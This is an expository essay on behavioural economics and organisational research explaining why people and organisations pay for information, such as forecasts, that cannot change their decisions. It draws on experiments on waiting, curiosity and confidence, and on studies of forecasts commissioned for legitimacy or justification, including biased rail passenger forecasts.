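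In another version, the reason given for waiting was that the shops had already closed for the day. This time 70% waited, close to the 69% who had waited to find out about the repair. But most of them bought the CD player after learning of the $90 bill, bringing the total who bought it in this version to 77%. People gave the repair bill extra weight only when they saw themselves as waiting to hear about it, and the delay alone did not put them off buying.

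The same result is a reason for caution about the waiting figures. If 70% of people put off a purchase just because the shops were closed, the 69% who waited for the repair bill can't all have been eager to know it. Many people probably put off decisions whenever it is easy to, and accept whatever reason they are offered.

The waiting figures show that most of those who waited could not have needed the answer. Bastardi and Shafir asked separate groups about different pairs of debts and found that 58% would wait to learn whether a debt was $1,000 or $5,000, 64% whether it was $5,000 or $10,000, and 88% whether it was $10,000 or $25,000. If each loan officer has a single cut-off, above which he refuses the mortgage, that cut-off can fall in only one of these ranges. The three percentages should therefore add up to no more than 100%, give or take sampling error, but they come to 210%. The percentages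 for a similar series of four questions about grades, from A+ down to B−, add up to 195%.

### When the choice is real

All these choices were hypothetical, and waiting cost little or nothing. Waiting for free information does no harm if the person then uses it correctly, so a student can reasonably check who is teaching a course before signing up. But many participants used the information differently than they would have if they had known it from the start.

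Bastardi and Shafir ran two studies with real stakes. In the first, 45 Princeton students could enter a raffle for a cassette player that listed at $99.99. The winner would pay either $10 or $30, depending on whether the dean's office funded the research. Of the students who knew straight away that the price was $30, 57% entered, compared with 23% of those who could decide immediately or wait until the end of the class to hear the price.

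Only 32% of the second group waited, and more than half declined at once, although the price could only be the same as the first group's or better. Most of the refusals behind this apparently large effect therefore came from people who never waited, and the theory about waiting doesn't explain them. The percentages correspond to about seven people who waited, five of whom then declined, which is too few to settle much.

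The second study used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can accept the split or veto it, which leaves both with nothing. Bastardi and Shafir told 133 Stanford students that a partner in another room would divide $10, either evenly or by keeping $8 and leaving $2. Among those who knew that the offer was $2, 80% accepted it. These students would surely have accepted $5 too, so no more than about 20% needed to see the offer before deciding. Yet in the group that could wait to see the offer, 43% did so, and more than four fifths of them vetoed it after learning that it was $2. Overall, 35% of this group vetoed the $2 offer, compared with 20% of those who knew the offer from the start.

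The ultimatum game is better evidence than the raffle, since more people took part and the people who turned the money down were those who had waited. But a student who wanted to decide immediately had to tick a box giving up the right to veto, and Bastardi and Shafir accept that some may have disliked doing so. Those students may have waited to keep the veto rather than to learn the offer.

Neither study can show which decision was better. Bastardi and Shafir argue that people's choices when they simply know the facts are closer to what they really want. One of their reasons is that the choice after waiting depends on which alternative happened to be in doubt, as the mortgage versions show. Most people seem to agree. In a small survey, 28 people read about an admissions officer who accepted an applicant with a known B average but rejected him after waiting to find out that the grade was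 a B. All of them thought this unreasonable, and all but one thought the first decision showed the officer's true preference. Bastardi and Shafir do allow that having to wait for a fact could improve people's decisions if they tend to neglect it when it is in front of them.

### Nurses and doctors

In *The beguiling pursuit of more information*, Redelmeier, Shafir and Aujla (2001) tested whether professionals, who make such choices for a living, do better than students. They sent medical scenarios to 1,206 clinicians: 171 dialysis nurses, 461 urologists and 574 academic physicians. Each clinician received at random either a version with all the facts or a version in which one fact was missing at first and then became available. Both versions contained the same information by the time of the decision.

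The nurses considered whether they would donate a kidney. Of those who knew from the start that they were a suitable donor, 44% were willing, compared with 65% of those who first decided to take a compatibility test and then found that they were suitable. The urologists showed a similar difference when considering surgery for a patient with prostate cancer, as did the physicians when considering emergency treatment for a patient with chest pain.

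A compatibility test is useful because nobody can donate a kidney to a patient whose body would reject it, so the nurses' scenario is not an example of information bias. It shows instead that having to seek a fact can change a decision even when the person was right to seek it. Commitment may also explain part of the difference, since agreeing to a test is already a step towards donating. Shafir worked on both this study and the student experiments, so it is not an independent check, but it extends the finding to large groups of people with relevant training.

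A medical test that won't change the treatment may still help with another decision. For example, a patient who learns how long she is likely to live can use that estimate to decide whether to retire or move closer to her children.

### Asking people first

People may also want more information than they will use because they misjudge how soon they will make up their minds. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (Klein and O'Brien, 2018) reports this misjudgment. For example, a director who expects to need ten market reports may order all ten and be sure of her view after the third. This mistake differs from wanting a report that could never matter, because the other seven could still have changed her decision when she ordered them. It can cost just as much, though buying the reports one at a time would avoid much of the expense. *Examining the replicability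 of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister and colleagues, 2024) repeated 26 online experiments and found a significant effect in the original direction in 14 of them, including Klein and O'Brien's.

If people wait because they haven't thought through what they would do after each answer, asking them to do so should help. Tversky and Shafir found that people follow the sure-thing principle once they are aware of what they would choose under each outcome. They suggest that people facing uncertainty are often reluctant to work through the possibilities themselves. This is encouraging for the test in the previous section, which begins by asking the decision-maker what they would do after each answer.

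Bastardi and Shafir's evidence is more mixed, because making the comparison between versions obvious almost completely stopped the answer from distorting the choice. They gave 34 people both versions of the CD player problem, one after the other, so that each person could see what they had chosen when the $90 bill was certain. Only one switched from buying the player in one version to refusing it in the other. In the same test with the course problem, nobody who had registered under the less popular professor declined after waiting.

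It did much less to stop people waiting. In the CD player problem, 56% still chose to find out about the repair, compared with 69% of those who had seen only the uncertain version. With 34 people, that gap could easily be due to chance. Asking a board in advance what it would do after each forecast may therefore protect its decision, even if the board still wants the forecast. However, the participants had little reason not to wait, since the sale lasted all week and the answer was free.

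## Experiments on paying for useless information, and the motives they separate

In the waiting experiments the answer was usually free, so they can't show how much people would give up for information they can't use. Other researchers have made people give up money, time or effort to get such information. This also helps to separate people's motives. Researchers can keep the answer useless while changing something else about it, such as how pleasant it is likely to be, and see whether people will give up more for it.

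### Paying to feel surer of a choice

In *Paying for confidence*, Eliaz and Schotter (2010) found that people about to make a risky choice were willing to pay to learn how likely it was to turn out best, even though the information would not affect what they chose. Eliaz and Schotter call this the confidence effect, the desire to feel surer of choosing well by ruling out bad news, even news that would not change the choice.

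Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, and the chance that the left box holds it is 90% if a coin landed heads and 60% if it landed tails. You should choose the left box in both cases, and if you don't know how the coin landed, your chance of winning is 75%. Would you pay a dollar to learn how the coin landed?

Good news would raise your confidence to 90%, and bad news would lower it to 60%. The two are equally likely, so your confidence would on average stay at 75%. The dollar is well spent only if the rise would please you more than the fall would disappoint you, and someone who pictures only the good news will overlook this.

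The forecaster who is right 70% of the time would put the plant's board in much the same position. The directors should build whatever she predicts, but she would predict "low" in 46% of cases, and they would then build with less confidence than if they had never asked her.

Eliaz and Schotter ran several further treatments to rule out other explanations for the payments. One way to distinguish confidence from curiosity is to have a stranger pick the box. Someone who wants to feel sure of her own decision should then lose interest in the information, while someone who is curious about the prize should still want to know where it is.

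### Curiosity about a question already on one's mind

Most people don't know how many bricks there are in their house, and few of them care. A theory of curiosity therefore has to explain why people want the answers to some questions and not others. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, start from what they call an information gap, a question that a person is aware of but can't answer for certain. In their model, how someone feels depends on what she believes and on how much attention she pays to each belief. Her desire for an answer is the sum of three terms:

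- instrumental value, which is how much better she can do in later choices if she has the answer
- curiosity, which is what she gains by settling the question while paying it the same attention as before
- motivated attention, which is what she gains or loses because the answer makes her think about the question more

Their definition of instrumental value is slightly broader than Bastardi and Shafir's. It also includes information that makes a choice more or less enjoyable without changing it, such as the nutrition facts on a dessert that a dieter has already decided to eat.

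In the model, a person's curiosity about a question equals the attention she gives it multiplied by the uncertainty she expects the answer to remove. The model measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when she is sure of the answer and highest when all the answers seem equally likely. Suppose she thinks the chance of "yes" is 50% for one yes-or-no question and 90% for another. The entropy is 1 bit for the first and about 0.47 bits for the second, so if she gives them equal attention, she will be about twice as curious about the first. If she never thinks about the number of bricks in her house, she won't be curious about it, however uncertain she is.

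Attention to a question depends in turn on importance, salience, and surprise. A question is important to someone if her happiness depends on the answer, even if she can do nothing about it. It is salient if something has recently brought it to mind. Surprising news makes people pay attention to a question until they get used to what they have learned.

Golman and colleagues tested these ideas in five online experiments with 2,361 people in all. In two of them, people tried to solve picture puzzles and could win $2 by getting three particular ones right. The last puzzle was so hard that more than half failed it. Those who failed then learned that they had missed the bonus, and the researchers offered to show them the solution. To see it, they had to keep clicking "yes" without knowing how many clicks it would take.

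The researchers varied the importance of the last puzzle by changing how hard the other two were. When those were easy, 78% of the people who failed the last puzzle had missed the bonus because of that puzzle alone. When the other two were hard, only 7% had. The solution could no longer earn them any money, but people were more willing to work for it if failing that puzzle had cost them the bonus.

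In the other three experiments, people guessed which emotion each of 40 photographed faces was showing. They could find out how well they had done by completing a dull three-minute task for no pay. Some could win a bonus of either $1 or 5 cents for getting at least half the faces right. They knew they would hear whether they had won even if they skipped the task, so doing it would add only their exact score and rank.

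| What the researchers varied | Price of the answer | Condition with more demand | Condition with less demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the last puzzle | 10 clicks | 25% (usually the only one to cost the bonus) | 14% (usually one of several) |
| Time since the puzzle | 5 clicks | 64% (same day) | 38% (next day) |
| Bonus on the face test | 3-minute task | 42% ($1) | 31% (5 cents) |
| Time since the face test | 3-minute task | 30% (15 minutes) | 19% (a day) |
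| Difficulty of the face test | 3-minute task | 59% (easy) | 44% (hard) |

The percentages show how many people paid the full price, except in the fourth row, where they show how many opened an emailed link to the task within an hour of getting it. That row is the weakest evidence in the table, because the gap over the whole week people had to respond could be due to chance. In that week, 46% of those emailed within 15 minutes of the test opened the link, compared with 37% of those emailed a day later.

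The results support the idea that people want useless answers more when a question matters to them and is fresh in their minds. But participants gave up little to get those answers. For one of the puzzle experiments, the same researchers recruited people to a three-minute study for 25 cents and the chance of a bonus. At that rate, the people who did the extra task gave up roughly 25 cents' worth of time for their score, and more than half of those who could have won $1 declined to do it. Curiosity is clearly a motive, but these experiments don't show whether anyone would spend $50,000 to satisfy it.

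If curiosity works this way, demand for forecasts should jump after a dramatic event draws wide attention to a question, even among people with no decision to make about it. One forecast may also create demand for the next if it surprises readers but settles only part of a question. Golman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people guessed the easternmost state of the United States, which is Alaska. They were more curious about the answer when they heard one at a time that three guesses were wrong than when they heard it all at once.

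### Looking when the news is likely to be good

The experiment in the last row of the table tests motivated attention. The researchers gave some people mostly easy faces and others mostly hard ones, so average scores were 83% and 47%. Each person then saw how people had scored on an earlier test, with two scores marked 20 points apart, one of which was their own. Both marked scores were above average for some people, who could only get good news, and below average for others, who could only get bad news.

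Of the people who could only hear good news, 60% did the extra task to find out which score was theirs, compared with 54% of those who could hear either good or bad news and 39% of those who could only hear bad news. These groups differed in ability as well as in what they expected to hear. But the researchers assigned the easy and hard tests at random, and 59% of those who took the easy test did the extra task, compared with 44% of those who took the hard one. Struggling through a hard test may also make people less willing to do more work, though in the researchers' analysis the score that people could expect accounted for the difference.

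Nearly four in ten people worked unpaid to learn whether they had done badly or very badly. In the model's terms, their curiosity outweighed their wish not to think about the result.

Investors show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Golman and colleagues cite studies finding that investors tend to check the value of their portfolios when markets are up but not when they are down, which researchers call the ostrich effect. People are also more likely to check their bank balance just after payday.

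*Information Aversion* (Andries and Haddad, 2017) offers a different explanation. In its theoretical model, investors dislike receiving a flow of news, so they check their savings only occasionally. The model predicts that more risk-averse investors will look less often, and that investors will look less when share prices are low or volatile. The observed pattern could therefore come from a dislike of thinking about losses or from a more general fear of news. The face test is better for telling these explanations apart, because its participants could receive only one piece of news and their interest still depended on how good it was likely to be.

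Avoiding information out of dread does more harm when the information would be useful. According to Golman and colleagues, people often decline medical tests that could guide their treatment, even when the test is free and requires only ticking a box while giving a blood sample. The ordinary theory of information can't explain this, since a patient could take the test and ignore the result.

People who refuse an accurate source may accept one whose bad news is less conclusive. The University of Michigan's *OK, doc—just give it to me…skewed?* describes research by Yesim Orhun and others on "skewed" information. A positively skewed source gives rare but convincing good news and common but mild bad news. For example, it might raise a person's estimated chance of a good outcome from 50% to 95% a quarter of the time and lower it to 35% the rest of the time. A negatively skewed source does the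 reverse, so its bad news is rare but nearly conclusive. Almost everyone who had turned down highly accurate sources also turned down negatively skewed ones, but a substantial proportion were willing to hear from positively skewed ones.

But if this person would change course only below 25%, such a source can't change her decision, even if she finds it much easier to listen to.

### Do people want less uncertainty for its own sake?

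In Golman and colleagues' model, people like to reduce uncertainty about any question that holds their attention. This is consistent with many earlier experiments, in which people tended to prefer learning an outcome early to learning it late when the information had no use. But in the doctoral dissertation *Experimental Studies on Information Economics*, Guan (2024) reports a joint experiment with Ryan Oprea and Sevgi Yuksel in which most people avoided information beyond what they could use.

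A computer picked one of ten balls, six blue and four red, and participants won $10 if they guessed its colour. Before guessing, they could learn which group the ball belonged to. Suppose one group has five blue balls and the other has one blue and four red. Someone who learns the group should guess blue for the all-blue group and red for the mixed one, and will be right nine times out of ten.

A more informative version splits the mixed group in two, with one blue and one red ball together and three reds by themselves. The participant then sometimes learns for certain that the ball is red, and at other times learns that it is equally likely to be red or blue. But she will still be right nine times out of ten, so the extra detail is worth nothing to her.

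Participants ranked 16 of these groupings and said how much of a $5 allowance they would pay for each. Most (77%) ranked the two groups above the three, the opposite of what they would have done if they had simply liked to know more. Another grouping would have given them one fewer correct guess in ten than either of these, and so was worth $1 less. The two-group version ranked above it 81% of the time, but the three-group version did so only 40% of the time, so the useless detail led most people to prefer a source that would earn them less.

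The same pattern held across the whole list. More informative groupings were generally more popular, but only because they also tended to be more useful. Among equally useful groupings, people ranked the more informative ones lower and offered less for them. About two thirds of the 163 participants belonged to groups that shared this aversion. A quarter showed the opposite preference in their rankings, but they were not reliably willing to pay more for the extra detail.

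Guan and co-authors tested several explanations. One was confusion about how to use the groups, but 98% of people's guesses were the best possible. Another was trouble foreseeing what they would guess, but it made no difference when 54 of the 163 participants made all their guesses first and saw them while ranking the groupings. To test whether a dislike of risk played a part, the researchers paid a further 61 people $1 for every ball they guessed correctly out of all ten, so chance did not affect their pay. Their rankings were broadly similar, although the amounts they offered were too erratic to show a clear pattern.

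The remaining explanation, which Guan and co-authors favour, is mental effort. To value a source, a person has to consider each thing it might reveal, decide what she would do, and combine the results. More detail makes this harder, so people settle for a rough estimate and cautiously set it too low. As evidence, the researchers report that among equally useful groupings, people took 47% longer to work through the most informative than the least informative. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people had to enter a separate guess for each group. More informative groupings tend to have more groups, so they would take longer even if no single guess were harder. The case for mental effort therefore rests mainly on having ruled out the alternatives.

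Guan and co-authors suggest a reason why people want useless information in some experiments and avoid it in others. When information has no use at all, people don't need to work out what it is worth, so curiosity or a wish to know early can influence their choice. When it has some use, people have to value it, and surplus detail makes that harder. They warn against applying findings from one kind of setting to the other. Their own experiment deliberately left out anything that would make the information entertaining, and it used coloured balls, which few people have strong feelings about.

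That experiment is probably the closer comparison for someone choosing between a short forecast and a long one, since the forecast they buy is usually of at least some use. If its result applies to forecasts, a 200-page forecast will often be harder to sell than a single probability that settles the same decision. An organisation that insists on the 200 pages probably has some reason other than liking detail.

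### Misjudging what information is worth

People may also buy useless information because they think it is useful. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports an experiment with 500 people recruited online. The researchers measured how far participants' beliefs moved in response to evidence, and then let them buy evidence.

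A computer chose one of two decks, green or purple, with equal probability. One deck had more diamonds and the other had more spades, and participants knew the exact numbers. After seeing a card drawn from the chosen deck, they stated the chance that it was the green one. If the decks were nearly alike, a card was a weak clue, and a perfect reasoner might move only from 50% to 52.5%. If they were very different, one card could move her to 73% or higher. Participants typically changed their estimates too much after a weak clue and too little after a strong one. The switch from overreaction to underreaction came at a clue that should have moved them to about 64%.

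In a later part of the experiment, people decided how many cards to draw. One card cost 50 cents, two cost $1.50 and three cost $3. When the clue was worth less than 57%, the best choice was to buy none. Yet most people bought at least one card when the clue was worth 55%, and even when it was worth only 52.5%. When the clue was worth 73%, the best choice was to buy three, but 81% of people bought fewer.

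In this experiment, people lost far more by ignoring good evidence than by buying poor evidence. Their stated beliefs determined their chance of winning a bonus of $100 rather than $10, so more accurate beliefs earned more on average. Under this kind of scoring rule, a card that is right with probability p raises the chance of the larger bonus by about (p − 0.5)². A 52.5% card was therefore worth roughly 6 cents, and someone who paid 50 cents for it lost about 44 cents. When cards were 73% accurate, three were worth roughly $7.40 more than they cost, and one was worth about $4.30 more. Someone who bought one instead of three therefore gave up about $3, and someone who bought none gave up $7.40.

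Misreading the clues explains only part of this behaviour. Augenblick and colleagues fitted a curve to people's answers, in which the perceived strength of a clue, measured as the logarithm of the odds, is 0.88 times its true strength raised to the power 0.76. On that curve, the average person treats a 55% clue as about a 56.5% clue, which increases its apparent value by two thirds but still leaves it below the 57% at which a card pays for itself. The average person treats a 73% clue as about a 71% clue, which should still have led people to buy three cards.

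Something else must therefore have affected what people bought. Some participants misread clues far more than average. People also gave too little weight to the number of clues when they saw several at once, which would make a second or third card seem less valuable than it was. Augenblick and colleagues add that some people may have been curious to see the card and some may have avoided the extreme choices of none and three. But they note that neither reason explains why most people (73%) bought none or one rather than two or three. Those who bought more cards also tended to move their beliefs further on other questions, though this link was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

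People did recognise a completely useless clue. When both decks had the same number of diamonds, 69 of 72 people kept their estimate at 50% after seeing a card. They made mistakes when a clue had a little value. This may be why a forecaster who is slightly better than guesswork can attract too much business from buyers who would never pay someone they knew to be guessing.

Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern among people with more money at stake. They examined more than five million transactions in a sports betting market and over four million daily prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and each day's news carried little information about it. In the options market this continued until about two weeks before the options expired, after which prices moved by about the right amount or too little.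 Market prices also reflect attitudes to risk, so the match with the experiment is only suggestive. But it gives buyers of long-range forecasts a reason to be wary of updates, because a small revision can easily seem more important than it is.

People also misjudge what a new source adds to the ones they already have. In another of Guan's experiments, 100 people chose between pairs of sources that had one source in common. They picked the more useful pair only 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. When Guan combined each pair into a single source with the same information, they picked correctly 77% of the time. Most seem to have ignored the shared source and chosen whichever of the other two looked better alone.

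A company that already has an in-house forecast could make this mistake by choosing a consultant on accuracy alone. Suppose one consultant is more accurate but relies on the same sales data as the in-house team, while another is less accurate but interviews customers. The more accurate consultant may add almost nothing to what the company already knows.

### A preference or a mistake

Someone who pays for information that can't change her choice may be making a mistake, or she may simply like knowing. The payment alone doesn't show which. But a mistake should shrink as people gain experience or think harder, and there is no obvious reason why a liking for information should.

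By this standard, over-reading weak evidence is a mistake. In Augenblick and colleagues' experiment, people who did better on a short test of careful reasoning over-read weak clues less, and everyone over-read them less after a few rounds of practice. Curiosity looks more like a preference. In one experiment, Golman and colleagues explained to participants that finding out their score could not affect their pay, but 15% got this wrong when asked. With those people excluded, participants still did more unpaid work to learn their score when the bonus was larger.

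The confidence effect is harder to classify as a preference or a mistake. People may know that their confidence is as likely to fall as to rise and pay anyway because they would enjoy the good news so much. That is a preference, but paying without having considered the bad news is a mistake. Asking people to write down how they would feel after each result might separate the two.

The same question arises when people refuse information. I. J. Good argued in 1966 that anyone who maximises expected utility should always accept free, relevant information. Neth (2023), in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points out that this argument assumes the person is certain she will revise her beliefs correctly in response. If she isn't certain, refusing can be rational, and is sometimes the only rational choice.

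In the plant example, if the directors would lose their nerve and cancel after every "low" from the 70% forecaster, her free forecast would cost the company $2.6 million on average. Even a one-in-ten chance that they would react this way brings the average cost to $260,000. Bastardi and Shafir's experiments suggest that such worries are reasonable.

Neth's argument gives a good reason to refuse a forecast that can't change a sensible decision, but a weaker reason to refuse one that can. The 90% forecaster is worth $1.8 million to a board that uses her forecast correctly, so the directors would be better off without it only if they were quite likely to misuse it, or would misuse it badly. The argument also doesn't explain why Guan's participants avoided surplus detail, since they correctly used almost everything they learned.

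### When paying for curiosity becomes an error

A person who spends three minutes finding out her test score, knowing that it is useless, has not necessarily wasted her time. She might otherwise have spent them on a crossword. If she pays with her own money, understands what she is getting and enjoys it as much as she expected, it is hard to call her choice a mistake.

Excess demand for information becomes an error when people record the expense under the wrong purpose. Suppose the owner of a small firm pays $5,000 for a forecast of next year's economy. The subject fascinates her, and she would happily pay that much for a year of good reading about it. If she records the forecast as research for a hiring decision, she may think she has already done her research and turn down a $1,000 customer survey that would have shown her how many people to hire. She then loses the benefit of the survey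 as well as the $5,000, and she may not notice because her budget lists the forecast as spending on the decision.

A more common problem is that people satisfy their curiosity with other people's money or time. In these experiments people gave up their own time, effort or winnings, which limited how much information they sought. A manager who would pay $200 of her own money to satisfy her curiosity about the economy may order a $30,000 forecast if her employer is paying. Unless the forecast improves a decision, the employer has spent $30,000 to give her $200 worth of pleasure. If her curiosity also holds up a project for a month, everyone waiting for it loses time.

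Offering a manager the forecast after her decision is final can help show how much of her demand is curiosity. If she no longer wants it, she probably wanted it to make the decision or to feel sure of it. If she still wants it, she is at least partly curious, and the company can let her read it later, when it may cost much less and can't delay the decision.

A manager's dread can also cost other people money. Suppose the manager in charge of the plant suspects that demand will be low, and doesn't hire the 90% forecaster because she wants to avoid an unpleasant meeting about it. The company then loses a forecast worth $1.8 million. This loss won't appear in the accounts, because they don't record the value of a forecast that nobody ordered.

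## Forecasts commissioned to justify a decision or to show competence

Besides the forecasts that managers order out of curiosity, organisations pay for forecasts that nobody inside them particularly wants to read, because having the forecast is useful.

Some buyers commission a forecast to justify a decision they have already made. A mayor who has promised voters a tram line might order a passenger forecast because the ministry that would pay for the line expects to see one. Others commission a forecast to gain legitimacy. A hospital might order a ten-year forecast of patient numbers because other hospitals have one and its regulator would think it badly run without one. Both uses are symbolic, since the buyer wants the forecast to defend or display a decision rather than to make it.

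The mayor needs a high ridership forecast and will want a different forecaster if the first one predicts few passengers. The hospital needs a thorough report from a respected firm and will accept almost any number in it. Forecasts bought to justify a decision are therefore likely to be biased, while a forecast bought for legitimacy can be honest and still have no effect.

### Why organisations ask for more information than they use

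In *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol*, Martha Feldman and James March (1981) tried to explain why organisations gather information they don't use and then ask for more. If managers wanted information only for making decisions, they would collect it before deciding, look at what they had before requesting more, and ignore anything that couldn't affect the decision. According to Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations*, Feldman and March thought people in organisations often do the opposite: "They ask for reports and do not read them."

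Reports go unused partly because people can take in only so much and many reports turn out to be irrelevant. But this doesn't explain why a manager with a pile of unread reports orders another one, so Feldman and March looked at incentives.

The people who gather information are usually not the people who use it. A data department may care more about how much it supplies than about whether anyone needs it, and managers rarely pay for the extra reports they request or the forecasts they order out of curiosity. Shank, writing as head of the library at the University of California, Los Angeles, says in *Management, Information and the Organization* that institutions don't penalise departments for collecting too much data and seldom put a price on gathering it.

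Hindsight adds to the demand. Managers know that some of their decisions will look wrong later, when everyone can see which fact would have helped. To prepare for this, they gather information about more possible outcomes than they can consider. (This shades into protecting themselves from personal blame, which is a motive in its own right.)

Organisations also collect a lot of information to keep watch rather than to make a particular decision. Most of it never leads to any action, but that is poor evidence of waste. Suppose a monthly cash forecast costs a company $500 and shows nothing unusual in 59 months out of 60, but in the other month gives an early warning that saves $60,000. The forecast is worth $1,000 a month on average, twice what it costs, although an auditor would find that the company had acted on only one forecast in five years.

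People also produce more information when they use it to win arguments. If the sales department produces an optimistic forecast, the finance department may respond with a gloomy one, and the chief executive, trusting neither, may order a third. Feldman and March describe this as competition among "contending liars", and they doubt that any simple reward scheme would make their reports reliable.

Their best-known explanation is that asking for information is a signal. A manager can't easily show that she has good judgement, because the results of her decisions may take years to appear and depend partly on luck. But she can immediately show that she has gathered a lot of information. People in modern organisations believe that good decisions come from studying the consequences, so a thick report reassures them that she knows what she is doing, whether or not it influenced her decision.

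A forecast bought to show competence can lose its value as a signal when others buy forecasts too. Suppose ten hospitals compete for grants, and one buys a $50,000 forecast and looks better run than the rest. If the other nine then do the same, the hospitals have spent $500,000 in total and none stands out. Yet a hospital that stopped buying forecasts might look careless, so all ten continue.

Feldman and March's explanations are hard to tell apart, because the same unread report could fit several of them. Charging managers for the reports they request would be one way to separate two of them. If managers ask for too much because others bear the cost, their requests should fall sharply. If they mainly want to look competent, they may keep ordering reports their superiors will see and cut only those nobody notices.

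### The general who needed the forecasts

The economist Kenneth Arrow served as a weather officer in the US Army Air Forces during the Second World War. Mike Norman Economics' *Lars Syll — Why economic forecasting is such a worthless waste of time* (2014) reproduces his account, from the book *Eminent Economists*, of some colleagues there who had to forecast the weather for the following month. The group's statisticians found these forecasts no better than chance. The forecasters accepted this and asked for permission to stop. They were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good, but "he needs them for planning purposes".

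Arrow's written account differs from a popular version of the story, in which he makes the forecasts himself and writes to the general suggesting that he disband the unit. WW2 Online's *Early Life*, a summary of his oral history, also has him checking forecasts and never making them. Conversable Economist's *Weather economics and Ken Arrow* (2014) quotes a 1995 interview in which he joked that the army had put him in research because it knew he couldn't forecast. His service is not in doubt. Marginal Revolution's *Kenneth Arrow, weather officer* (2018) quotes a history by Till Düppe and Roy Weintraub that dates his commission to September 1943 and places him at a weather research facility in Asheville, North Carolina. The general's reply is less certain, because Arrow recalled it decades later and gave only approximate wording.

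The reply may make some sense, because an army's supply officers, pilots and engineers may all need to plan for the same weather, and one shared assumption helps them coordinate even if it is wrong. But the long-run average for the month would have served as that assumption just as well, with almost no effort. If it usually rains on 30% of days, and a worthless forecast predicts 10% one month and 50% the next, officers who act on it will pack too few tarpaulins and then too many. The forecasts make more sense if the planning procedure required them.

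During the war, Arrow also worked out how planes crossing the Atlantic could use the winds to save fuel, which was scarce. According to WW2 Online, the theoretical saving was 15 to 20%, but his superiors did not appreciate it. Düppe and Weintraub say the method became standard on North Atlantic routes after the war. So if Arrow remembered correctly, the same service insisted on forecasts it knew were useless and passed over a calculation that could have saved it fuel.

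### Doing what a competent organisation does

Feldman and March were mainly concerned with how people look to others when they make decisions. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan made a related argument about whole organisations. They argued that organisations adopt the formal practices their society considers rational, and that this brings them acceptance and resources whether or not the practices help with their work. One of their examples is econometric analysis, which may help convince investors that a firm's plans are sound even if nobody reads or believes the analysis.

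Following these practices to the letter can get in the way of the work. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations often deal with this by continuing the formal practice separately from the work, which people do as they see fit. A forecasting unit might publish a careful report each year while the managers who set the budget go on using last year's figures plus 3%. This can happen even when the forecasters are conscientious and the managers sincerely believe that every well-run organisation should have a forecast.

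Abrahamson and Beaumard (2008), in *What Lies Behind Organizational Facades and How Organizational Facades Lie*, explain why outsiders encourage organisations to display competence. Organisations depend on outsiders for resources, and those outsiders look for visible signs of efficiency, so organisations put up what earlier researchers called a façade. A forecast can be part of that façade because a regulator can check in five minutes whether a hospital has one, but might need months to find out whether the hospital makes good decisions.

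In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*, a study of how governments use research on immigration, the political scientist Christina Boswell (2009) distinguishes three ways organisations use expertise. The instrumental use is to shape policy. In the legitimising use, an organisation gains authority by being seen to have expert knowledge. In the substantiating use, it draws on expert knowledge to support a position it already holds. The last two correspond to legitimacy and justification as motives for commissioning forecasts. The difference between them should be easiest to see when a forecast turns out badly for the buyer.

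| Use of the forecast | What the buyer needs | Likely response to an unwelcome result |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | An accurate answer | Reconsider the decision |
| Legitimising | A respected author and a proper method | Publish it and carry on |
| Substantiating | Support for a position | Dispute it, shelve it or order another |

### Who asks for the analysis, and for whom

Ann Langley (1989), in *In Search of Rationality*, studied how people used formal analysis in three organisations. She found that their purposes fell into four main groups: information, communication, direction and control, and symbolism. She also found that the purpose depended on the relationship between the person who asked for the analysis and the people who carried it out and received it.

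If the directors are unsure whether to build the plant, they might order a demand forecast to inform their decision. An engineer who wants to run the plant might order the same forecast to persuade the directors. A chief executive might tell a reluctant sales department to prepare it, to make the department take the project seriously. Or the directors might order it after they have decided, to show shareholders how careful they have been. One report could serve all of these purposes at once, so there may be several true answers to why an organisation commissioned a forecast.

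Langley concluded that formal analysis and social interaction are closely linked, although people often think of them as opposites. *Formal analysis and strategic decision making* (Langley, 1991), a later article based on three organisations, suggests that the more people need to deal with one another over a decision, the more formal analysis they may need. Her article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Between “Paralysis by Analysis” and “Extinction by Instinct”*, adds that conflict and uncertainty seem to make people produce more analysis, though the analysis may have little effect on the decision. She acknowledges that other researchers think formal analysis is better suited to situations with little conflict.

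Three organisations are enough to show that people commission analysis for all these reasons, but not how common each reason is. If Langley is right about conflict, though, organisations may order the most forecasts when forecasts are least likely to change anyone's mind. Suppose half the directors put the chance of high demand for the plant at 90% and the other half at 10%, and the threshold for building is 25%. If the forecaster who is right 70% of the time predicts "low", the optimists' estimate falls to 79%, and they still want to build. If she predicts "high", the pessimists' estimate rises to 21%, and they still don't. The directors may argue for months and agree that they need a forecast, although neither prediction would change any of their votes.

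### Passenger forecasts for new railways

Transport planning offers much better numbers, because anyone can compare a passenger forecast with the number of people who later travel. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2005) compared forecast and actual traffic for 183 road and 27 rail projects in 14 countries. The rail forecasts were too high by 106% on average, and nine in ten were overestimates (Steins, 2005, *Most Public Works Forecasts Off By 100%*). About half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20%, but *The 'Dark Side' Of Transit Forecasting* (Steins, 2005) reports that road forecasts overall showed no serious bias in either direction.

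Flyvbjerg's later article *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* puts the average error in rail passenger forecasts at −51.4%, which is the same gap measured as a percentage of the forecast instead of the actual number of passengers. If planners expect 206 passengers and 100 arrive, the forecast is 106% too high and the number of passengers is about 51% below the forecast. The article also puts the average cost overrun for rail at 44.7%. A railway with both average errors would cost about three times as much per passenger as its planners expected.

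Honest forecasters could produce some of this bias, although its scale makes it look deliberate. Researchers can check forecasts only for railways that were built. A government that funds the proposals with the highest passenger forecasts will tend to choose ones whose forecasters guessed too high, just as the winning bids in oil auctions tend to be too high. But governments also choose among road projects, and the road forecasts were not seriously biased. Selection is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless rail projects compete much harder for money.

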